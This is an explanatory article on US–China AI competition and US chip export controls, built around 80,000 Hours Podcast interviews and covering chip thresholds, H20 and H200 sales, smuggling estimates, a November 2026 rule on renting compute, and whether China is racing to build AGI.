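# US–China AI competition and chip export controls on The 80,000 Hours Podcast

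## The episodes and the chip rules they discuss

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Export controls are government rules that forbid or require a license for the sale of specified goods to specified countries or buyers. According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the purpose is to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training builds a model from data, inference runs the finished model, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time.

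80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address large global problems. *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* is its interview series, with many episodes lasting two or three hours. Since 2020, several guests have discussed AI in the United States and China.

### The episodes

The earliest episode is no. 69, from February 2020. Rob Wiblin talked to Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the writer of ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. They discussed what Western observers got wrong about China's AI plans and its ability to carry them out.

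Chips became the main subject with episode 155, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), published on 22 June 2023 with a full transcript. Heim researched compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Wiblin wanted to know whether governments could keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands by controlling access to supercomputers, and doubted they could do so for long.

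Episode 193 (18 July 2024) deals with China most directly. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Sihao Huang, whom 80,000 Hours introduced as a technology and security policy fellow at the research organisation RAND and a PhD candidate at Oxford. He had spent the 2022–23 academic year in Beijing. Rodriguez asked how capable Chinese AI was, how China regulated it, and whether China could get around the export controls by building its own chip industry.

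Three episodes followed at the end of 2025. In no. 227, Wiblin interviewed Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a former OpenAI board member. CSET's *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) dates the episode to 5 November. They mainly discussed whether the US is really racing China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, they also discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. No. 230, in December, was with Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had since joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It was about how far governments should regulate AI at this stage. No. 231, also in December, was with Paul Scharre, executive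 vice president of the Center for a New American Security, and was about how autonomous weapons will change war.

Episode 238, on 10 March 2026, featured Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to 80,000 Hours, they discussed whether advances in AI could threaten nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding an adversary's submarines. The podcast feed also carried an interview from another show, *The Cognitive Revolution*, with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the main chip controls were introduced.

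The dates of the episodes matter because the chip rules kept changing. Ding spoke more than two years before the US restricted AI chips as a class. When Huang spoke, the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell in China was the H20, a deliberately weakened model. Toner's episode came out a month before President Trump agreed to allow sales to China of a chip several times faster than the H20.

### Why chips, and why the machines that make them

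An AI project needs data, algorithms and compute. As Wiblin and Harris summarise it, Heim's case for regulating compute is that anyone who obtains data or algorithms can copy them, while AI chips, the processors built for AI models' calculations, are physical objects. Two people can't use a chip's full capacity at once, and only a few companies supply them. Serious developers also need many chips. In 2023, Heim thought that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time.

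That leaves only a few buyers to watch, though Heim did not expect this to be easy. At the time, nobody kept track of where AI chips went. He added that a chip is much harder to control once it has left the country than in a domestic data centre, where the owner can cut off a customer who rents it. Renting can also undermine controls that cover only shipments, because a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one abroad. US rules did not address this until November 2026.

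The supply is narrow because of how factories make chips. A machine uses light to print a pattern onto a coated silicon wafer. Finer patterns fit more transistors on the chip, and each transistor uses less energy. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing a process node and name it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light at 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC's process for making the H100, the chip at the centre of the early controls, relies on EUV.

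A factory without EUV can still make some advanced chips by splitting one fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips this way. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the last, so costs rise and more chips come out faulty. China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses reports of a Chinese prototype. A prototype is still some way from a machine that can print wafers all day in a factory.

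### From Huawei to the October 2023 thresholds

The first restrictions targeted Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and ASML's EUV machines. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of firms that Americans may not supply without a licence. In 2020 it extended the ban to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. Meanwhile the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. Most other Chinese companies could still buy whatever Nvidia sold.

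That ended on 7 October 2022. The new rule applied to chips that had both a processing speed above a set level and a rate of data transfer to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The rule included transfer rate because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links between them leave expensive processors idle.

The rules covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia cut the link speed on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second, left their processing speed for AI work unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese firms bought many of them. Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours that stockpiles of these two chips did much to help Chinese developers reach the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

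In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on links and adopted two measures of processing alone. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can usually do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a limit on density, a company could design small chips that each stay under the limit on total processing performance and package several together.

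For chips meant for data centres, the rule set two tiers:

- A chip needed a licence, which the US would normally refuse for China, if its total processing performance was 4,800 or more, or if it was 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- A weaker chip could go to China only after the exporter had notified the Commerce Department. This tier covered performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and also performance of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

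Nvidia lists the fastest version of the H100 at 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It advertises twice that number, but the higher figure relies on a shortcut for matrices with many zeros, which the rule leaves out. Multiplying 989.4 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance of about 15,830. The chip measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,830 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

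The H20 is the same piece of silicon with much of its processing capacity switched off. It reportedly performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a density of 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

| | H100 | H20 | Licence line | Notification line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,830 | 2,368 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 5.92 | 3.2 |

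The H100 exceeds both licence thresholds more than threefold. The H20 is 32 points, or a little over 1 per cent, below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is under 3.2, so it falls outside both parts of the notification tier. Given these figures, the H20 was almost certainly designed to stay under the regulation's limits.

The thresholds did not cover memory. The H20 moves data to and from memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35. A language model writes an answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read much of the model again for each piece, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. On paper the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, but the gap is much smaller for inference.

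### The H20 ban, its reversal and the H200

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 for roughly this reason, telling Nvidia that it would need a licence for any chip with the H20's memory or link speeds. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself three months later and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume.

In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200 to China. The H200 pairs the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so its total processing performance is the same 15,830, or 6.7 times that of the H20. It exceeded the October 2023 thresholds, and officials had started from a presumption of denial when reviewing applications to sell chips of this class to China. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced that presumption with case-by-case review and added security conditions.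 Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

The department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in the Associated Press story *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026). The total covers Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from its competitor AMD, and the two companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000.

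Deliveries, however, ran far behind approvals. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Part of the delay was on the Chinese side, where Beijing issued import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries under these licences to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

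Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's product generation then rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to the podcast guest), had resigned.

### The rule of November 2026

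The day before, the Commerce Department had filed a rule addressing the gap that Heim's remarks about cloud computing imply. In a statement issued with the rule, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November.

According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports a controlled chip, to any country, now needs a licence if they know the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means access to more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance, counted across all the sites that a provider has linked to work as one. An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,830,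 so the threshold is about 758 H100s. That is somewhat below the thousand-chip orders that Heim had in mind in 2023 and far below the size of the clusters that train frontier models now. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It makes an exception for companies based in the US. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

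As of December 2026, the rules on renting chips are stricter than they have ever been, while the rules on buying them are looser than in 2023. The January rule still stands, and the government can still license H200 exports to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that sales of the older chips needed no further restriction, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Nvidia has stopped shipping despite holding approvals, but it could presumably start again without any change in the law.

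Congress, rather than the administration, may decide whether Nvidia can sell its next generation of chips, called Blackwell, to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach a ban of at least 18 months to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it has not yet voted on this one.

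## The case for withholding advanced chips from China

Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours that neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to rush out AI systems it doesn't understand, but each may do so if it expects the other to. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He said one way out is for one side to be so far ahead that there is no race. He thought the controls had opened a gap that brought the US close to this by July 2024, so Americans could regulate AI, or even slow it down, without worrying that China was right behind them.

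On this view, the US can give up part of its lead to gain time to test its systems. Sihao Huang also wanted talks with Beijing in case the gap closed.

He also wanted the controls to be narrow. He described their purpose as keeping China from capabilities that threaten human rights or American security, while leaving the rest of its economy alone. Chinese companies should still be able to run TikTok or recommend products in a shopping app. The 2022 limit on links between chips was partly meant to allow this, since recommending videos doesn't take thousands of tightly linked chips. But the H800 was still good enough for training and the H20 for inference, so Sihao Huang concluded that officials would have to keep revising the limits as methods changed.

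Some dangerous systems would fall below any compute threshold officials could set. He mentioned biological design tools, which take orders of magnitude less compute than the largest language models. China could also download a powerful American model if its developer published it, or steal an unpublished one. So the argument applies mainly to large general models. Toner came to a similar view by comparing the controls with the government's reasons for them. The government first justified the controls by citing China's military and its human rights abuses, but she told 80,000 Hours that a drone carries a much smaller chip than an H100 and that face recognition doesn't need a huge data centre. Of the reasons officials have given, only the wish to limit very advanced AI fits the chips they restricted.

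### Heim's argument for compute, and how long it holds

Heim's argument depends on compute being countable as well as scarce. If a company has 5,000 H100s, its maximum compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time available. Over six months, that is at most about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly eight times the size of GPT-4's training run, though the real figure would be lower because chips never run at full speed for months. Data has no comparable measure. As Heim told Wiblin and Harris, a gigabyte of Wikipedia is more useful to a developer than a gigabyte of Reddit, and there is no agreed unit for the quality of an algorithm.

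Counting chips is useful only if chips largely determine what a model can do. To argue that they do, Heim relied on scaling laws, the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. When he spoke in 2023, the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months.

Because of this growth, Heim expected controls to matter more over time. If chips become twice as fast and the leading developers also use twice as many, their compute rises fourfold. A Chinese developer limited to the old chips would then need four times as many to keep up, and sixteen times as many after the next round. Heim did not think the rules of the time would have this effect, because Nvidia could keep raising the processing speed of the chips it sold to China as long as it limited the links between them. He put the resulting penalty at 10 to 30 per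 cent, which a determined developer would accept, and suggested that it should be tenfold or more. The October 2023 thresholds closed this loophole four months later.

He was more confident about withholding chipmaking machines than about withholding chips, and he would have preferred a treaty to either. Toner draws the same distinction. She judges a control by what the buyer will do instead. A country that can't buy American light bulbs will buy them somewhere else, but only ASML sells EUV machines, and American companies make most of the software for designing chips. She thought the US government had neglected these stronger controls while it argued about chips, and colleagues of hers questioned why officials were granting so many licences.

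Gregory Allen, who has made his case at the Washington think tank CSIS and on other podcasts, treats the two halves as one design. The Wire China (2023) called him one of Washington's most influential analysts of the chip controls. His 2022 essay *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which is on the reading list for Heim's episode, describes four restrictions, each blocking a way around the one before. China can't buy the best AI chips, it lacks the American software to design its own, it lacks the machines to manufacture a design if it gets one, and it lacks the American components to build those machines.

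Allen was less impressed by how the Biden administration carried this out. In December 2024, on the China and technology podcast ChinaTalk, he and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed the latest rules, which covered high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor). Chinese companies had already been stockpiling, so the rules may have been partly obsolete the day they came out.

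Heim presented compute as a barrier that weakens over time. Wiblin asked when somebody might be able to train GPT-4 for $100,000 instead of $100 million, a thousandfold drop that requires about ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every year and that better hardware halves its price every two years. Together these give one and a half halvings a year, so ten take roughly seven years. He expected it to take longer in practice, because AI companies had stopped publishing their methods and chips' memory was improving more slowly than their arithmetic speed. Wiblin thought it would take 15 years at most.

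An advance that makes it cheaper for a small company to train a model as capable as GPT-4 also lets a large company get a much better model out of the chips it already has. Heim therefore hoped that governments and responsible companies would stay ahead and use their stronger models to defend against everyone else's, with some monitoring of data centres. Those defences would have to act faster than any person could supervise, and neither he nor Wiblin found this comforting. Controls on compute therefore provide a limited time in which somebody has to build the defences.

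### How Sihao Huang's 2024 estimates have held up

Sihao Huang estimated that China produced 10 to 100 times fewer advanced wafers than the rest of the world. Wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, and he counted those at 7 nanometres or below as advanced. He expected the shortage to last several years because Chinese factories depended on machines imported before the rules tightened.

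This still looks about right. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom CSIS interviewed about the controls, forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. His measure also reflects the lower speed of Huawei's chips, so it isn't quite the same as counting wafers. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a former National Security Council official said American analysts had always assumed it could do this without loss. They focused on volume, because a company that fits 15,000 chips into a rack but can make only four racks hasn't gained much.

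Huawei's announcements also overstated what Chinese factories could do. Toner pointed out that TSMC had manufactured the silicon for at least one generation of Huawei's best AI chips, when export controls should already have prevented it. In a 2025 CSIS paper on DeepSeek and Huawei, Allen reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million dies (individual pieces of silicon) for Huawei. That would be enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each.

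Sihao Huang thought China could probably build its own EUV machines, or find a way to do without them, by 2030 or later. He stressed how much else China would have to learn to make. EUV machines need near-perfect mirrors, which require polishing machines with precision bearings that German and Japanese companies make better. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, which is at the early end of Huang's estimate.

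His figure for smuggling now looks low. He guessed that tens of thousands of restricted chips, worth close to $1 billion, had reached China, and warned that this was very uncertain. At $25,000 each, $1 billion buys 40,000 chips. But *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Its median estimate was 140,000, worth about $3.5 billion at the same price. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth had arrived in the three months after the US stopped sales of the H20. Even so, the roughly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for export by May 2026 are about six times that median, although Nvidia and AMD had delivered few of them by that summer.

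The estimate for models is now the most out of date. In July 2024, Sihao Huang put China 1.5 to 2 years behind, because several Chinese models were approaching the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained around the second half of 2022. In an interview recorded in September 2025, Toner put the gap at six to twelve months. The narrowest gap she had seen was three months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and DeepSeek's R1. She said that, as far as she knew, no Chinese company had matched o1's successor in the nine months since OpenAI previewed it.

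Two measurements from late 2026 put the gap at about the same size or smaller. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models available to the public. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only cybersecurity.

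Neither figure directly compares the two countries. Both leave out closed Chinese models, so the true gap could be smaller. They also leave out models that American companies use internally but haven't released, so it could be larger. Sihao Huang counted from when OpenAI trained GPT-4, while Raschka compares public models. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have given a gap of 16 months in July 2024, which is still much longer than three.

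### Does a narrow gap mean that the controls failed?

China has never had to rely on its own chips. Its developers stockpiled A800s and H800s while they were legal, bought H20s for most of the period since, rented compute abroad and used smuggled chips. The full policy that Sihao Huang defended has never really been in force, so we can't judge from the gap how well it would have worked.

Catching up is also easier than leading. Followers benefit from the falling cost of training, and they can train a model on a better model's answers, a shortcut called distillation. Wiblin and Heim discussed this in 2023 as a reason open models might keep up.

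Besides, a comparison of the best models doesn't show how much compute each side has. In 2023, engineers in Beijing told Sihao Huang that they were combining old and new Nvidia chips with Huawei's and even with gaming graphics cards. Training runs on such systems could crash every few days. Huang also described a start-up from Tsinghua University whose researchers had published an idea very close to the one behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, shortly before Sora came out. They had worked on images first because video took more compute. A shortage like this might reduce the number of experiments a company could run, or the number of copies of a finished model, long before it affected benchmark scores. Toner doubted that American companies could stop China from stealing a model, but she pointed out that a thief still needs chips to run it and to develop the next one.

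These are good explanations, but if a wide gap shows that controls work and a narrow one shows only that they leaked, nothing could count against the controls. Heim's argument does imply a prediction. If controls hold, the gap in compute should grow every year, and the gap in models should follow if compute still matters as much as he thought. The gap in models has shrunk, so either the leaks were large enough to cancel the effect or efficiency matters more than he assumed, and it's hard to tell which from public evidence.

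The cause makes little difference to Sihao Huang's main argument. He wanted the US to have a lead that would let it slow down and be more cautious, and three months leaves little room for that. The controls still have some value, because they have probably kept China further behind than it would otherwise be and may limit how widely Chinese companies can use their models.

### The case for selling

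The best-known opponent of the controls is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that the policy had failed. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50, and Chinese companies were turning to local suppliers. His argument depends partly on software. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's programming tools. As long as Chinese developers do too, their work makes an American product more valuable, and the US government can still cut them off. Once they move to Huawei, the US loses both the revenue and the ability to cut them off, and Huawei gains customers who help it find faults in its products.

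Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, argues in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024) that the controls changed the incentives of Chinese chip factories. Beijing had subsidised domestic makers of chip machinery for years, but the factories preferred foreign machines because they were better. The controls gave them a reason to work with local suppliers.

The usual reply is that China was already building up its own chip industry, so the controls added little to that effort. According to Toner, Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that the US would try to cut it off, and US action against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term confirmed this. Sihao Huang put China's national chip fund at more than $100 billion, and it kept growing after a corruption scandal in which the city of Wuhan lost billions on a factory whose founders had no relevant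 experience. But Toner considers it an empirical question how much the controls boosted Chinese industry. She said she had not seen a very good answer, and that both camps tend to assume the one that suits them.

Triolo's argument seems strongest against controls on chipmaking machines, the controls Heim and Toner trust most. To answer it, they have to argue that copying the machines takes so long that China's extra motivation hardly matters. The evidence so far supports this for EUV machines but is less clear for simpler ones.

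Another weakness of the argument from dependence is that Beijing also decides how dependent China becomes. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington was debating whether to sell. Toner thought this might be a bargaining position, but in 2026 China rationed its imports of H200s. Beijing will presumably allow imports of the chips Huawei can't yet supply and block them once Huawei can. Sales would then relieve China's shortage of compute in the years when it matters, without creating lasting dependence. Toner argued that withholding chipmaking machines does more to keep China dependent, since a country that can't make advanced chips has to keep buying them.

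Part of the disagreement is about what winning means. Toner noted that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, defined it as a larger share of the chip market. By that standard, every chip sale to China is a success, regardless of the gap between American and Chinese models.

### The Gulf

Companies made a similar argument for sales to the Gulf states, where the US had provisionally agreed to large data centres in 2025. They warned that China would supply the chips if America didn't. Toner rejected this outright. The reported deal with the United Arab Emirates involved hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips, and Chinese manufacturers, which were struggling to meet demand at home, had nothing comparable to offer.

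She did see an advantage in such deals. The US has chips but is short of electricity and building permits, while the Gulf has plenty of land and energy. A data centre there under full American control, run like a military base abroad, might carry few risks. She worried about deals that give local rulers ownership of the chips or the right to use them, because these governments are autocracies with close ties to China. If compute is becoming a source of national power, as the companies themselves say, such deals would give a lot of that power to unelected royal families.

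Toner had some sympathy for renting compute to foreign customers instead of selling them chips, an approach that Heim and the Center for a New American Security were promoting. But customers who rent know the owner can cut them off, and may look for another supplier.

### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang lost his position while this argument was still going on. According to the timeline in *AI and spies* (2026), The New York Times reported on 29 October that he had been the target of a Chinese spy plot. US intelligence officials believed that Alice Huang, a Chinese executive with links to the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, had been passing information to Beijing. The newspaper, citing unnamed sources, also reported that Megaspeed was suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI and Spy Scandal* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the officials had "concluded"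 she was passing information.

In a fictional scenario, Nvidia's board announces an investigation on 8 November after Jensen Huang acknowledges an extramarital affair, and the company's shares fall by as much as 8 per cent. Huang resigns on 12 November, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, becomes interim chief executive. China's foreign ministry calls the spying allegations baseless, and Beijing accuses Washington of using them as a pretext for a technological blockade.

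Jensen Huang had pressed Trump to ease the restrictions on China, according to Global News' *Nvidia’s CEO is facing a suspected spy affair scandal*, so the affair has politically hurt the case for selling chips. It doesn't affect the argument that sales keep China dependent, which people with no stake in Nvidia also make. The allegation about Megaspeed matters more here, because if one company diverted a large number of chips, the smuggling estimates would be too low. Megaspeed says it is investigating whether it complied with the controls and will work with the US government.

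## Whether China is racing to build AGI

People who say the US and China are racing to AGI may mean that Chinese companies want to catch up with American ones, that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI, or that fear of China drives American developers. Any of these could be true without the others. Sihao Huang and Toner think Chinese companies want to catch up. Toner says the Chinese state supports work on AGI, but she doubts that its leaders are racing to build it. Sihao Huang doesn't think fear of China motivates most American engineers. Ding and Scharre are more interested in which country makes better use of AI, and a country could do that without building AGI first.

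### What drives American developers

Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours that an average engineer at Google DeepMind probably worries about competition from OpenAI and Anthropic, not about how Baidu or Alibaba score on benchmarks. He attributed this partly to the lead that export controls had given the US. That lead has since shrunk, so Americans may now feel more pressure from China.

Sihao Huang said that in Washington, by contrast, the idea of a race motivates many people in national security, and he thought rightly so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It names CSET, where Toner works, and RAND, where Huang worked, among the organisations involved. Two of the podcast's main guests on China therefore come from institutions that, by this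 account, helped to spread the idea, though both qualified it on the show.

Wiblin worried that "because of China" had become an easy way to justify whatever people already wanted to do. Toner agreed that groupthink was a danger, but thought the mood had softened during 2025, partly because Trump's advisers wanted to sell chips to China. Even if fear of China doesn't motivate engineers, it could still speed up American AI by making officials less likely to interfere with the companies.

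### Ding's corrections

In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ding argued against four common beliefs: that China's AI effort began with a government plan in July 2017, that the central government runs it, that China had overtaken the US, and that nobody in China discusses the safety or ethics of AI.

The 2017 plan came from the State Council, China's cabinet, and got a lot of attention abroad. Ding said that companies and local governments were already working on AI by then, so in a sense the central government was following them. Ministries, cities and companies each had their own strategies, which sometimes conflicted with Beijing's. Private labs at companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba did most of the leading research.

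Western observers read the plan as a sign that they had to catch up, while Chinese strategists thought China was behind because the Obama White House had published three papers on AI in 2016. Ding pointed out that saying they are falling behind helps government agencies get money.

He had built an index of data, hardware, research and commercial activity to compare the two countries, and China scored about half as high as the US. By 2020 he was unhappy with parts of it. For instance, he had used the number of mobile phone users as a stand-in for data, but that number is a poor predictor of who will build better self-driving cars.

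Ding also disliked the comparison with the Cold War. The superpowers could worry about a missile gap because they could count missiles, but nobody can count how much AI an army has. He preferred to compare AI with electricity, whose benefits came as factories reorganised around it. He feared that talk of a technological cold war might help cause one.

His point that there was no single plan held up for at least four years. In 2024 Sihao Huang counted four or five Chinese companies trying to match GPT-4, each with its own limited supply of chips. They were also cutting prices by 90 per cent or more to undercut each other. Huang noted that one might have expected a communist state to pool the chips for one big training run.

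### What Chinese companies want

Engineers in Shenzhen struck Sihao Huang as anxious to catch up with the US, but he found less excitement about AGI than in Silicon Valley. Many of the top labs had resigned themselves to having less compute and staying behind the frontier, and they saw their job as making consumer products "rather than building God". The heads of two government-backed institutes in Beijing were exceptions. One of them had said publicly that generally intelligent systems were plausible within about a decade.

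This description fits less well now. Toner called DeepSeek "very AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon and will be enormously important. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, so most of China's leading model builders were there.

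Statements like these are weak evidence, because they are easy to make and Alibaba sells cloud computing to people who believe them. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to first say what they mean by "AGI" and who they mean by "China". But American executives also have products to sell, and few people conclude from this that they aren't trying to build AGI. It seems fair to treat the Chinese companies the same way.

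### What the Chinese state wants

When Wiblin asked whether China was racing to build AGI, Toner began with two recent op-eds, one by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and one by Jack Shanahan, a retired general. Both praised China for putting AI to use while the US fixated on AGI. Her colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang had replied in a CSET post that China does both. China's large AI Plus programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors, and the country also funds research towards AGI.

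According to Hannas and Chang, this research follows several routes. Some projects use large language models, as in the US. Others imitate the brain, connect computers to brains, or put AI in robots that learn from the physical world. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents senior Chinese scientists who think relying on language models alone is a mistake.

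Toner accepted all this but treated what China's leaders believe as a separate question. She recommended ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to AGI, and told 80,000 Hours that she tended to side with the sceptic. The sceptic discusses a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Premier Li Qiang, reportedly about the government's 2025 work report. The report covered AI Plus and phones and computers with AI in them. If Liang had gone to argue for AGI, he seemed not to have succeeded. Toner added that the US government didn't seem AGI-pilled either, and that it might have good reasons.

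The strongest case that China is pursuing AGI is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025. It traces a series of steps from the 2017 plan onwards. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to pool compute and explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025, the same month in which President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. In August the State Council set AI Plus milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. On this reading, using AI widely and building AGI are two parts of one strategy, because widespread use funds the research and maintains public support.

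This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state fund work on AGI, but weaker evidence of how much the country's leaders care about it. As Toner explained, the Chinese term for AGI also means general-purpose AI, which can be as ordinary as a chatbot that does many jobs. Two of the Jamestown Foundation's examples are "general AI" contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui that were officially titled application competitions, so they may have had little to do with human-level AI. The article also treats Xi's 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement of AGI rather than an open one. Several of the steps came from cities and provinces, much as Ding would have expected.

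China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, contains evidence for both sides. It says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. The word "explore" also doesn't commit China to a date or a method. Most of what the plan says about AI concerns its use in the economy. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, says the goal is to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030.

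### How to tell an AGI programme from a policy of wide use

Much of the evidence people cite doesn't show whether China wants AGI or just better factories. A government with either goal would subsidise data centres and domestic chips and talk about leading the world.

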